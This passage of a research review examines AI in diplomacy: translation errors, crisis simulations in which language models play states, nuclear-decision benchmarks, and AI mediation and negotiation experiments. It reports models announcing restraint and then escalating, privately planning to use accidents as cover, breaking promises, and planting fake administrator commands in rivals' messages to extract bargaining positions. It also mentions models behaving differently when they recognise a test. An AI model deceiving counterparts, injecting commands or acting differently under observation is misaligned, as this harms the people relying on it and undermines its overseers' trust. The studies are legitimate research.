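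This matters for diplomacy because a formal statement resembles the speech, while an urgent telephone call between leaders resembles the interview. The comparison is limited because Ding ran each system only once on each text and was one of the two raters. The tests date from February 2026, so newer systems may do better. The human interpreters had no time to prepare, whereas a leader's interpreter usually knows the subject well.

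A simple count of errors can mislead. Ding cites a 2026 study by Ioannidis of official speeches in English and Greek, in which a human interpreter made 49 errors and an AI system made 28. The AI had an easier task, since it worked from a written transcript. Most of the interpreter's errors were omissions, and serious errors were about equally rare, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the AI. But the interpreter's serious errors mostly lost information, while the AI's changed which institution the speaker meant or what attitude the speaker took. In diplomacy, confusing two institutions or turning a reservation into a demand could do more harm than leaving out a sentence.

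Studies of written translation find problems with names and exact terms. In *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), two people fluent in English and Korean checked 650 translations by 13 systems and found errors in 459 of them, of which 266 involved names. The texts were full of difficult names and the systems are now old, so these results can't be used to estimate how often current models make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) tested models on writing statements for UN delegations. The drafts had roughly the right meaning but used few of the same words and phrases as the real statements. Different wording is not always a mistake, but small differences can matter in diplomacy, as in the dispute over the missing "the" in the English text of Resolution 242.

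Accuracy also varies between languages, partly because models learn from far more English than any other language. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025), which tests models on European Parliament speeches, reports that English made up 92% of the text in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3.1. The smallest models in that family translated most language pairs too badly for a useful comparison. A good result from English into Chinese is therefore weak evidence about how a model would translate Amharic.

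A correct dictionary translation can also mislead. The Chinese word *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence", also covers threats meant to force an opponent to do something. Even within English, a model may pick the wrong sense of a word. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at a Washington think tank, described asking a model about "deterrence in the Arctic". Its answer treated deterrence as a matter of policing and raised the possibility of arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs.

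### Errors that read well

The snowball answer did no harm because it was so absurd that any reader would know something had gone wrong. Readers also notice when a translation is garbled, so they blame the machine and ask for the original. But when a translation is fluent and wrong, the reader doesn't notice the error and takes it for what the other government meant.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a law question about a 200-acre piece of land. The Danish translation first gives the area as 200 acres and later as 200 hectares, which is about two and a half times as much. Both sentences are good Danish. In a treaty on a demilitarized zone, such a mistake could convince each side that the other was cheating.

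Better systems can therefore be more dangerous in one respect, because readers may miss more of their errors even if there are fewer to find. Suppose an old system makes ten serious errors in every 1,000 sentences, but nine are so clumsy that readers notice them. If a new system makes only two but both read perfectly, readers miss two errors instead of one. Readers may also stop checking after seeing hundreds of good translations in a row.

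Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, looked for the effects of such errors in a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate, move armies and earn points for keeping fewer troops than they could. In each of the 75 translated games, an AI model played all seven countries. Four communicated in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and one of five smaller models translated between the two groups.

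In 46 messages, the translator turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more of these errors had more clashes between armies and more failed moves (correlations of 0.34 and 0.32). The standard automatic score for translation quality hardly reflected these errors. It fell sharply when a translator added a phrase such as "here is the translation", though such additions had almost no connection with how the game went.

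The correlations are modest and don't prove that the errors caused the clashes, because the games also differed in language and translator. The translation models were small and mostly old, and a leading model would be much less likely to confuse disarmament with armament. But the result is a good reason not to judge a diplomatic translator by a general quality score.

Mohammed and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler test with short stories about one person. Native speakers of Arabic, Russian and Romanian read the translations and counted the people in them. Readers counted correctly only 77–81% of the time with the model that had the best or joint best quality scores in all three languages, and 87–89% of the time with a model that scored slightly lower in Arabic. The first model often changed "she" to "he" partway through a story, so one person seemed to be two. The paper also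 cites press reports of asylum applications that officials rejected after a machine turned "I" into "we", making it look as though more than one person was applying.

In the German games, translation tended to improve the players' coordination. The translators often made messages more formal, for example by turning "Let's stick to the deal" into "It is in our mutual interest", but the link between formality and better coordination was too weak to rule out chance. A translator that makes messages more polite can also make a threat sound milder than the sender intended, and a recipient who reads only the translation would have no way of knowing.

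## Simulated crises in which AI models play the states

AI models played those translated Diplomacy games, and researchers also use them to simulate crises between states. The researchers give a language model the role of a government, describe the situation and record what it does. The results are evidence about how a model might behave as a government's adviser or negotiator. They are evidence about communication in general only if models respond to messages for the same reasons people do, which nobody has shown.

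An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), each simulation had eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at the start, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but that most of the models produced rare bursts of violent or nuclear action. The model that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, was the only one that had not been trained using people's ratings of model answers. Companies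 replaced all five models long ago, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### A channel nobody had used yet

To find out whether communication matters, researchers have to compare games with and without it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) does this with a simple game. In each round, two copies of the same model simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for a player is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, then an attack by both sides, and last, doing nothing while the other attacks.

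These are the preferences of Fearon's gunslingers, so a promise of peace should have no effect if there were only one round. But the models weren't told how many rounds there would be, and a model that values a long run of peaceful rounds has a reason to wait.

In one variation, the models could send each other non-binding public messages. Another had three players, and in a third the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds. Chupilkin ran 20 games with each of four models in each condition. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war for each model, calculated from the averages and differences in the paper.

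| | No messages | Messages | Three players | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 30 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| All four | 65 | 42.5 | 81.3 | 100 |

When the models could send messages, there were 34 wars instead of 52. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini account for 17 of the 18 wars avoided, since Sonnet was peaceful with or without messages and GPT-5 nearly always attacked.

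Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict by letting the models signal their intentions and reciprocate restraint. The timing of the wars makes this very hard to believe. Players could not read a message until the round after it was sent, yet 51 of the 52 wars without messages and 33 of the 34 wars with them began in the first round. The entire drop of 18 wars therefore occurred before any model had read a message from the other.

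Messages could do little to reduce conflict after the first round, because almost all the games that got past it stayed peaceful to the end (28 of 29 without messages and 46 of 47 with them). The models mention trust and signalling more often in their private notes when messages are available (14% of entries, compared with 5% without), but notes from later rounds can't explain choices in the first.

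The share of wars in which both sides attacked also fell. Without messages, both sides attacked in 27 wars and only one did in 25. With messages, both attacked in 7 and only one did in 27. Chupilkin infers that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But we would expect most of this change if each player had simply become less likely to attack, without any coordination. If two players each independently attack with probability 0.7, both attack in 49% of games and only one does in 42%. At 0.4, the figures are 16% and 48%. The same calculation, applied to each model's war rate, predicts about 26 mutual attacks without messages and 12 with them, compared with the actual 27 and 7.

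The existence of the channel may itself have reduced the number of wars, because the prospect of talking in the next round gave the models a reason to make sure there was one. That would be interesting, because it would suggest that a hotline can calm a crisis before anyone uses it. Alternatively, mentioning public messages in the prompt may have made the game look like one about cooperation, and the models may have responded to that cue.

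The paper's annex doesn't settle the matter, because it includes only the prompt for the games without messages. That prompt also asks each model to write a "message", although the other player will never see it, so writing one can't be what differs between the two sets of games. We don't know how the prompt for the games with messages described the channel. Even one sentence in a prompt can greatly change the results. Every game had a limit of ten rounds, but Sonnet went from no wars in 20 games to 20 wars in 20 games when the prompt stated the limit.

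Another experiment could cheaply distinguish between these explanations. In some games, the models would receive each other's messages before making their first choice. In others, the prompt would describe the same channel, but the messages would be blank. If both versions produced the same number of wars, the content of the messages would not matter.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

In a larger tournament, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models could always communicate, but they could also lie. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely resembling the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear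 war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of them. Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's announcement only in the next turn, when it could compare the announcement with what the other had done.

The models' announcements matched their acts about 70% of the time, with rates of 75% for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. Claude's reliability depended on how aggressive its acts were. Acts that scored below 200 points matched its announcements 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, 70% of its acts were more aggressive than announced, and above 500 points, 60% were. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

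The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast. Payne counts an announcement and an act as matching if they are within 50 points of each other. At the bottom of the scale, a model could announce a formal protest (3 points), send troops on raids across the border (50 points), and still be counted as matching. Near the top, most neighbouring options are at least 75 points apart, so a model usually had to do exactly what it had announced to match. Payne also sorts the turns by what Claude did, not what it had announced, and an extreme act is unlikely to be milder than the announcement before it. Still, a rival that took Claude at its word would have been unprepared for most of its major escalations.

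Rivals seldom de-escalated after a threat. Payne counted 285 statements of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival de-escalated in the next turn after 27% of them. To judge whether the threats had any effect, we would need to know how often rivals de-escalated when they had not been threatened. Without that rate, the 27% can't be compared with the result of the human experiments, in which a free threat more than halved the number of first challenges.

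Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. In each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A model that conceded would therefore lose territory unless its rival conceded as much. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would bring disaster, such as the loss of allies or the fall of the government. The two sides had no way to sign an agreement, and a game could end in total victory, surrender or mutual destruction, or when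 time ran out. Unlike the states in Fearon's puzzle, Payne's leaders had no deal available to them. Their refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence about whether the same models would settle a dispute they could bargain over.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and kept to it, and it lost all four that it played against other models. Payne argues that its rivals escalated because they trusted it not to respond. This agrees with bargaining theory, in which a soft B that admits to being soft gets 15 instead of 35. A channel that makes honest messages more believable can hurt a side that honestly says it would rather not fight.

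When games had a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight against other models, and its average action rose from 78 points to 200. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another, defeat would destroy the model's government. Payne acknowledges that the deadline's effect can't be fully separated from the scenario's, but thinks the change is too consistent across scenarios for them to be the only cause.

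Payne also concludes that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other credible. The evidence is a single game in which two copies of Claude trusted each other's announcements, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 trusted each other just as much but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. These two games suggest that credibility matters less than the actions each side credibly announces. Since every game allowed announcements, the tournament can't show whether allowing them increased or reduced nuclear use.

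### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne's game includes accidental escalation, the kind of event governments build hotlines for. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even just a warning, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push the action one to three steps up the escalation scale. That model was then told the escalation was unintended, but its rival was shown only the action. The model could explain the accident in its next public statement or not mention it.

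Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and in some of those games models tried to exploit them. Claude wrote privately that an accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", because the rival might see both as parts of one plan. After another accident, Gemini wrote that it would "leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains". In one game, however, Claude expressed concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate deliberately.

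These few striking quotations can't show how common the behaviour was. The models also had no good alternative, because a rival in Payne's game had no way to check whether an escalation had been an accident, as Soviet forces could check Johnson's explanation about the *Liberty* in 1967. Payne's models also played the leaders themselves, whereas a real AI system should have officials above it who can order it to tell the truth.

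The accidents caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of limited nuclear strikes in the other. It had described those strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in the scenario where both sides were told to expect a first strike.

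### Promises in the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a better test of talk than Payne's game in one respect, because players need allies. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, nobody can keep winning alone for long, and no rule enforces promises. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that played at a human level. It combined a language model trained on people's games with a separate program that planned its moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) found that Cicero won mainly because of better strategy, not good communication.

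Duffy and colleagues built software that lets language models play the board game Diplomacy without special training. Each model they tested played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. For four of the models, they used GPT-4o to identify France's promises in eight games and check whether its next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises, Kimi-K2 broke 51%, and the other two fell in between.

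The four models broke between 10% and 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another country's army. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom. Mistakes may also explain part of the difference. The models often got support orders wrong, so the game rejected them, and GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Such mistakes would still leave an ally worse off, but they aren't evidence of deception.

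Duffy and colleagues also compared two strong models, o3 and Kimi-K2, with and without negotiation. The lead of o3 over Kimi-K2 was 3.1 points without negotiation and 0.65 points with it, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. In the games with negotiation, other players stayed friendly towards o3 even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues think o3 may have been reluctant to take territory from them. If so, talking restrained the stronger player. But the score reflects survival and territory rather than the amount of fighting, and 20 games per model are too few to be confident that negotiation changed the lead.

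One experiment found that AI models can obey commands planted in a rival's messages, a weakness human diplomats don't share. Duffy and colleagues made every other country Turkey's enemy and told the model playing Turkey to win some of them over. In some trials, the model could include a line of text disguised as an administrator's command, telling the recipient to obey. This worked 31% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. Sincere apologies did better than appeals to reason or fairness. The recipients were all copies of Mistral-Small, a small model with no instructions to resist such tricks. A government's system would presumably have better defences, but a foreign ministry that lets an AI system read a rival's messages still gives the rival a chance to instruct it.

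### What fifty words can change

If models are too quick to escalate, their users may be able to correct this with a few instructions. Elbaum and Panter tested this by repeating Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, another small model. They chose it because it had little safety training, which should make it hard to restrain. They scored each action from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran each version ten times.

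| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, high randomness | 6.37 | |
| Medium randomness | 3.96 | −38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

Randomness here means "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. The added instructions were under 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the average by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because officials without technical training can make these changes at no cost.

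Nuclear attacks disappeared when the model was instructed to consider de-escalation. But if a quarter of such simulations contained a nuclear attack, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten. The score also doesn't measure whether the countries achieved any of their aims, and a model can be restrained and lose everything, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's study. A small, lightly trained model may also be easier to steer than a large one.

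The bigger problem is that instructions can make models more aggressive as well as less. Duffy and colleagues wanted their Diplomacy players to stop wasting turns, so they wrote increasingly aggressive prompts, and in the last one they told the models that holding still never wins. The share of Mistral-Small's orders that kept a unit in place fell from 59% to 24%. A government in a crisis would write its own instructions, and a rival could not see them. So even if both sides used the same model, neither could infer from its own tests how the other's copy would behave.

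The language of a prompt can change whether a model recommends a nuclear attack. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival in the last round of a game. Each model answered 30 times for each combination of language and situation. When the country was already winning, so that a nuclear attack was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended one in 53% of the English runs, 13% of the Japanese runs, and all of the French and Portuguese runs. Five other models recommended the attack in most runs in every language.

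Touchent then gave Sonnet an English prompt and told it which language to think in. Sonnet recommended the attack in 93% of runs when thinking in English and 37% when thinking in Japanese. In Japanese, it often raised moral concerns and the millions of deaths, which the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of their victims, although no model mentioned Hiroshima. This is speculative, and the instruction to think in English had itself raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Even so, two foreign ministries could give the same model perfect translations of the same description of a crisis and get opposite advice.

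### Foreign policy as a multiple-choice test

Comparing simulations is slow, so other researchers ask models many separate questions. The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark of 2025 tested seven models on 400 scenarios, according to Elbaum and Panter. The models differed widely in how readily they escalated and were most aggressive when advising the United States or Britain.

Much of the same team has since written a benchmark on nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Eight models gave about 380,000 answers in total to questions based on 151 scenarios, with different countries and wordings. In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese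 model. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) and also the most likely to recommend a nuclear attack (1.9%).

Changing the country in an otherwise identical scenario also changed the models' answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a mistake, since countries may have good reasons to act differently. But it could cause trouble if an official used a model to predict what a rival would do. A prediction that North Korea would threaten nuclear war more readily than other countries would make the official more fearful, whether or not it was correct.

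The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. That is still far more agreement than random guessing would produce. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give that answer all five times in about 44% of cases. But an official who asked once couldn't tell whether the answer was the model's usual one.

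Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that fixed options leave out the open-ended parts of real negotiation. Diplomats invent new packages, decide what to concede first and build trust over months, which a choice between five lettered options cannot capture. They think the board game Diplomacy is also too simple, since it has a fixed board and rules that players cannot negotiate away. They searched the titles and abstracts of 79,954 papers and found only 12 that tested AI on statecraft. Seven of those used games such as Diplomacy as a stand-in for real statecraft.

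Jensen and colleagues used multiple choice because it lets them change one detail at a time and count the effect, and because military planners present leaders with a short list of options. Both arguments are reasonable. The researchers don't claim that the format resembles diplomacy. It is good for finding out whether the country or the wording changes a model's answer, but it can't show whether the model would make a good negotiator.

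Pozniak and Sania would rather test AI on small tasks with checkable results, such as spotting signs of escalation in a set of reports or finding an obligation hidden in a draft agreement. They also want comparisons with officials who work without AI. A ministry could learn more from these tests than from measuring a model's overall tendency to escalate, because it might give these tasks to a model.

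### Would a model in a ministry behave the same way?

The simulations leave out the people who would normally decide whether to act on a model's output. In Chupilkin's and Payne's games, models made every choice on both sides. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In those states, a model would more likely influence the options a leader sees than make the decision. These studies can't show how often a leader would take the model's advice.

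Comparing the models with people would help show whether the models are unusually aggressive. According to Jensen and colleagues, Max Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne's tournament had no human players, and experts given the same warning of annihilation in its first-strike scenario might also have attacked.

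Models also show signs of treating these crises as exercises. In Payne's tournament, Claude justified an escalation on the grounds that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", much as a player would cite the rules of a game. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A model that would refuse a real request may therefore look ruthless in a simulation. The opposite error is also possible, since a model that recognises a safety test may act more gently than it would in real use.

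Results for the same model vary widely between set-ups. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline and in all of those with one. In Touchent's game, where it had one last move and the enemy could not retaliate, it recommended a nuclear attack in at least 93% of runs in every language and situation. None of these figures is GPT-5.2's "true" rate. A model's behaviour can also change during a crisis, which cannot be seen by asking it separate questions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations with three older models and found that they accepted more harm to civilians in later turns than in earlier ones.

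Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in these studies, and they may be more or less aggressive. A government considering one would have to test it using the instructions, language and kind of crisis the government expects to use it with, and retest it after every update. It would also need many more runs than Payne's 21 games. If an AI adviser recommended a disastrous escalation in one crisis out of 50, a test of 21 crises would miss it about two times out of three.

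## AI that helps people negotiate: experiments and use by governments

In the simulated crises, AI models made the decisions. In other experiments, people with their own interests used AI to help settle a disagreement, which is closer to what a foreign ministry would want from it. Many of the results are encouraging, but some experiments measure whether AI leads more people to agree, others whether it helps them find terms that suit both sides better, and others only whether it makes the conversation more pleasant. Few of the experiments give people a strong reason to lie, although such incentives are the main obstacle when rival states talk.

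### Finding words that a group can accept

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to write statements that people with different opinions can all endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In groups of about five, each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the statements that did best. The participants ranked these themselves and criticised the group's favourite, and the system then wrote a revised version.

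To compare the system with people, the researchers made one member the mediator in each of 75 groups and offered mediators a bonus for every statement their group liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism, so it mainly shows that the machine was somewhat better at writing a first draft.

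The participants' own views also moved closer together. On average, the gap between the shares of a group for and against a proposal widened by about eight percentage points, giving the majority a larger lead. One person changing sides in a group of five changes the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no movement. However, views also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general rather than from AI. On Brexit, where opinions were firmly fixed, the views of a representative sample of 200 people did not move.

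Nobody in these groups gained or lost anything from the final statement, so they had little reason to lie, but they might have with more at stake. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total but were weighted at 36% in the revised statements, which suggests that a person could gain influence by complaining. A later article, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains that the system counts rankings rather than strength of feeling, partly because people could exaggerate how strongly they feel. But people can also misreport what they prefer. The article adds that participants who never speak to each other have little chance to build trust, and that without trust, a policy everyone supports in principle may fail. This is a serious problem for rival states, which may agree on a text and still not expect each other to keep to it.

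An earlier trial, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), gave one person in an online political argument an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a similar method during a war. From April to July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in online dialogues. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. They answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers.

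The software's main method was to score each answer by its support in the group that liked it least, so that a large group couldn't outvote a small one. If 95% of one group and 40% of another agree with an answer, it scores 40 and ranks below an answer with 70% and 65% support, which scores 65. A language model turned the best answers into polished statements, experts reviewed them, and the participants voted again. Ten statements, including five addressed to world leaders, won the support of at least 84% of the participants on every side.

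Konya and colleagues call this a case study rather than research, and they had no comparison group. The participants had already chosen to work for peace, and none of them could commit a government to anything. The project is therefore good evidence that the method can work across languages during a war, but weak evidence that it can bring enemies closer together.

### Mediating a quarrel

People behave differently when they feel wronged. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of thousands of text conversations in which people from more than 75 countries acted out a quarrel over a basketball jersey. The researchers gave the two sides different versions of the facts, so the buyer thought the seller had sent the wrong jersey and the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had also posted a bad review of the other. The two sides could settle the refund, the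 reviews and any apologies, and their pay depended on how much they got of what they wanted.

About 18% of these disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% in an earlier dataset of ordinary deal negotiations. In the disputes that failed, sellers tended to respond to buyers' anger with their own, and the buyers then became angrier. A mediator would have to prevent this escalation, but KODIS had no mediators, so it did not test whether one could.

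They also suggest that an AI mediator could misread people from other cultures. The researchers trained a statistical model on disputes between Americans to predict people's satisfaction from the emotions in their messages. It explained about 24% of the differences in satisfaction among other Americans but only 5% among South Africans. Either the AI that labelled the emotions misjudged the South Africans, or anger affects disputes differently there. An AI mediator between two culturally distant countries could face both problems.

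*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediators using the same quarrel. In 164 disputes, a person played the seller and an AI model played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none.

| | No mediator | Human mediator | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| Ended with somebody walking away | 54.2% | 58.0% | 47.3% |

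The AI mediator had the best record, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers would have needed about 340 disputes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap as large as the one between the human and AI mediators.

The evidence that the AI mediator calmed people down is better. After it sent a message, sellers' negative emotions fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators had no clear effect. But another AI model rated the emotions, and its ratings agreed with people's moderately well for anger and hardly at all for fear and sadness.

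The AI mediator may also have led to better agreements. It suggested a trade, such as a refund in return for deleting a review, in 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different issues, disputes with the AI mediator tended to produce more total value, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

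Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side valued every issue, so they did not have to learn this from people who might lie. Getting honest answers is the hardest part of mediating between rival states, and it is what went wrong in the laboratory test of a confidential mediator.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI system that talks to people before mediation begins. The system raised participants' self-reported trust and confidence about as much as human mediators did, and predicted their preferences with 36% less error. These results concern preparation, so they don't show whether the system would help people settle a dispute.

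### Helping after the deal

Bringing in the mediator after the two sides have agreed on a deal can make honesty safer. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports an experiment in which 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. In half the pairs, if the buyer and seller agreed on a deal, a language model then interviewed them separately, kept their answers confidential and proposed a revised deal. The revised deal replaced the original only if both accepted it.

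The timing matters because a secret is most valuable before the price is fixed. A buyer who urgently needs the address will hide this while bargaining, since the seller could use it to charge more. Once they have a deal, the buyer can admit to being in a hurry, and may learn that the seller wants a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment with a similar result. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like best, but only 42% recommended it before the auction, when doing so could have led to lower bids. After the auction, 94% of the winners recommended it.

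Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75, and the proposals mostly added practical terms, such as a payment date or who would handle the transfer. People with the AI mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for those without one.

This suggests that the deals improved, but Yang and Nyarko did not measure what the new terms were worth. The comparison group also was not interviewed, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention. Earlier software for improving finished deals did much worse. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it, perhaps because they had to reopen the negotiation themselves.

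The method depends on the first deal being secure. In the experiment, neither side could change the price without the other's consent. But no court can enforce a ceasefire. If a government signs one and then admits that its army is short of ammunition, a leak would give its rival a reason to attack. The method is more promising for details that would be of little use in a war, such as the timetable for a prisoner exchange.

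### A contest between AI negotiators

An AI can also do the bargaining itself. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. The negotiators, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer. Unlike in the groups using the Habermas Machine, each side could gain by deceiving the other.

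Negotiators with warmer instructions reached more deals, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. The warmer negotiators got less from each deal, but in the lease and job negotiations they came out ahead overall because they reached agreement more often. As an invented example, suppose a warm negotiator reaches a deal 90% of the time and gets 50 points from each, while a cold one reaches a deal 70% of the time and gets 60. The warm one averages 45 points per negotiation and the cold one 42.

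This is encouraging for diplomacy, where a failure to agree can do serious harm. But Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones. The ratings also came from AI counterparts, though they correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings from people who negotiated with the same systems.

The negotiator that won the most for itself slipped commands into its messages that made the other model reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for more whenever an offer fell short of that position. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4% of all negotiators. The trick exploited the same weakness that let planted commands work in the Diplomacy games. A government whose AI negotiator fell for such a trick could lose much more than one bargain, because its rival would learn how much the government was willing to concede.

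The overall winner planned carefully before negotiating and had instructions to hide its plans. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and its counterparts still rated it highly. Since everyone used the same model, careful instructions seem to have made a large difference.

Yang and Nyarko cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which more than 200 people could use AI as an adviser or let it negotiate for them. They preferred the adviser, although they got better results when the AI negotiated. Governments would presumably be at least as reluctant to let AI negotiate for them.

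### When only one side has the better persuader

A government could also use AI to argue for its own position instead of helping both sides, as a mediator should. Researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). For most of these conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI model.

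The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, an AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by about 7.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Listeners mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

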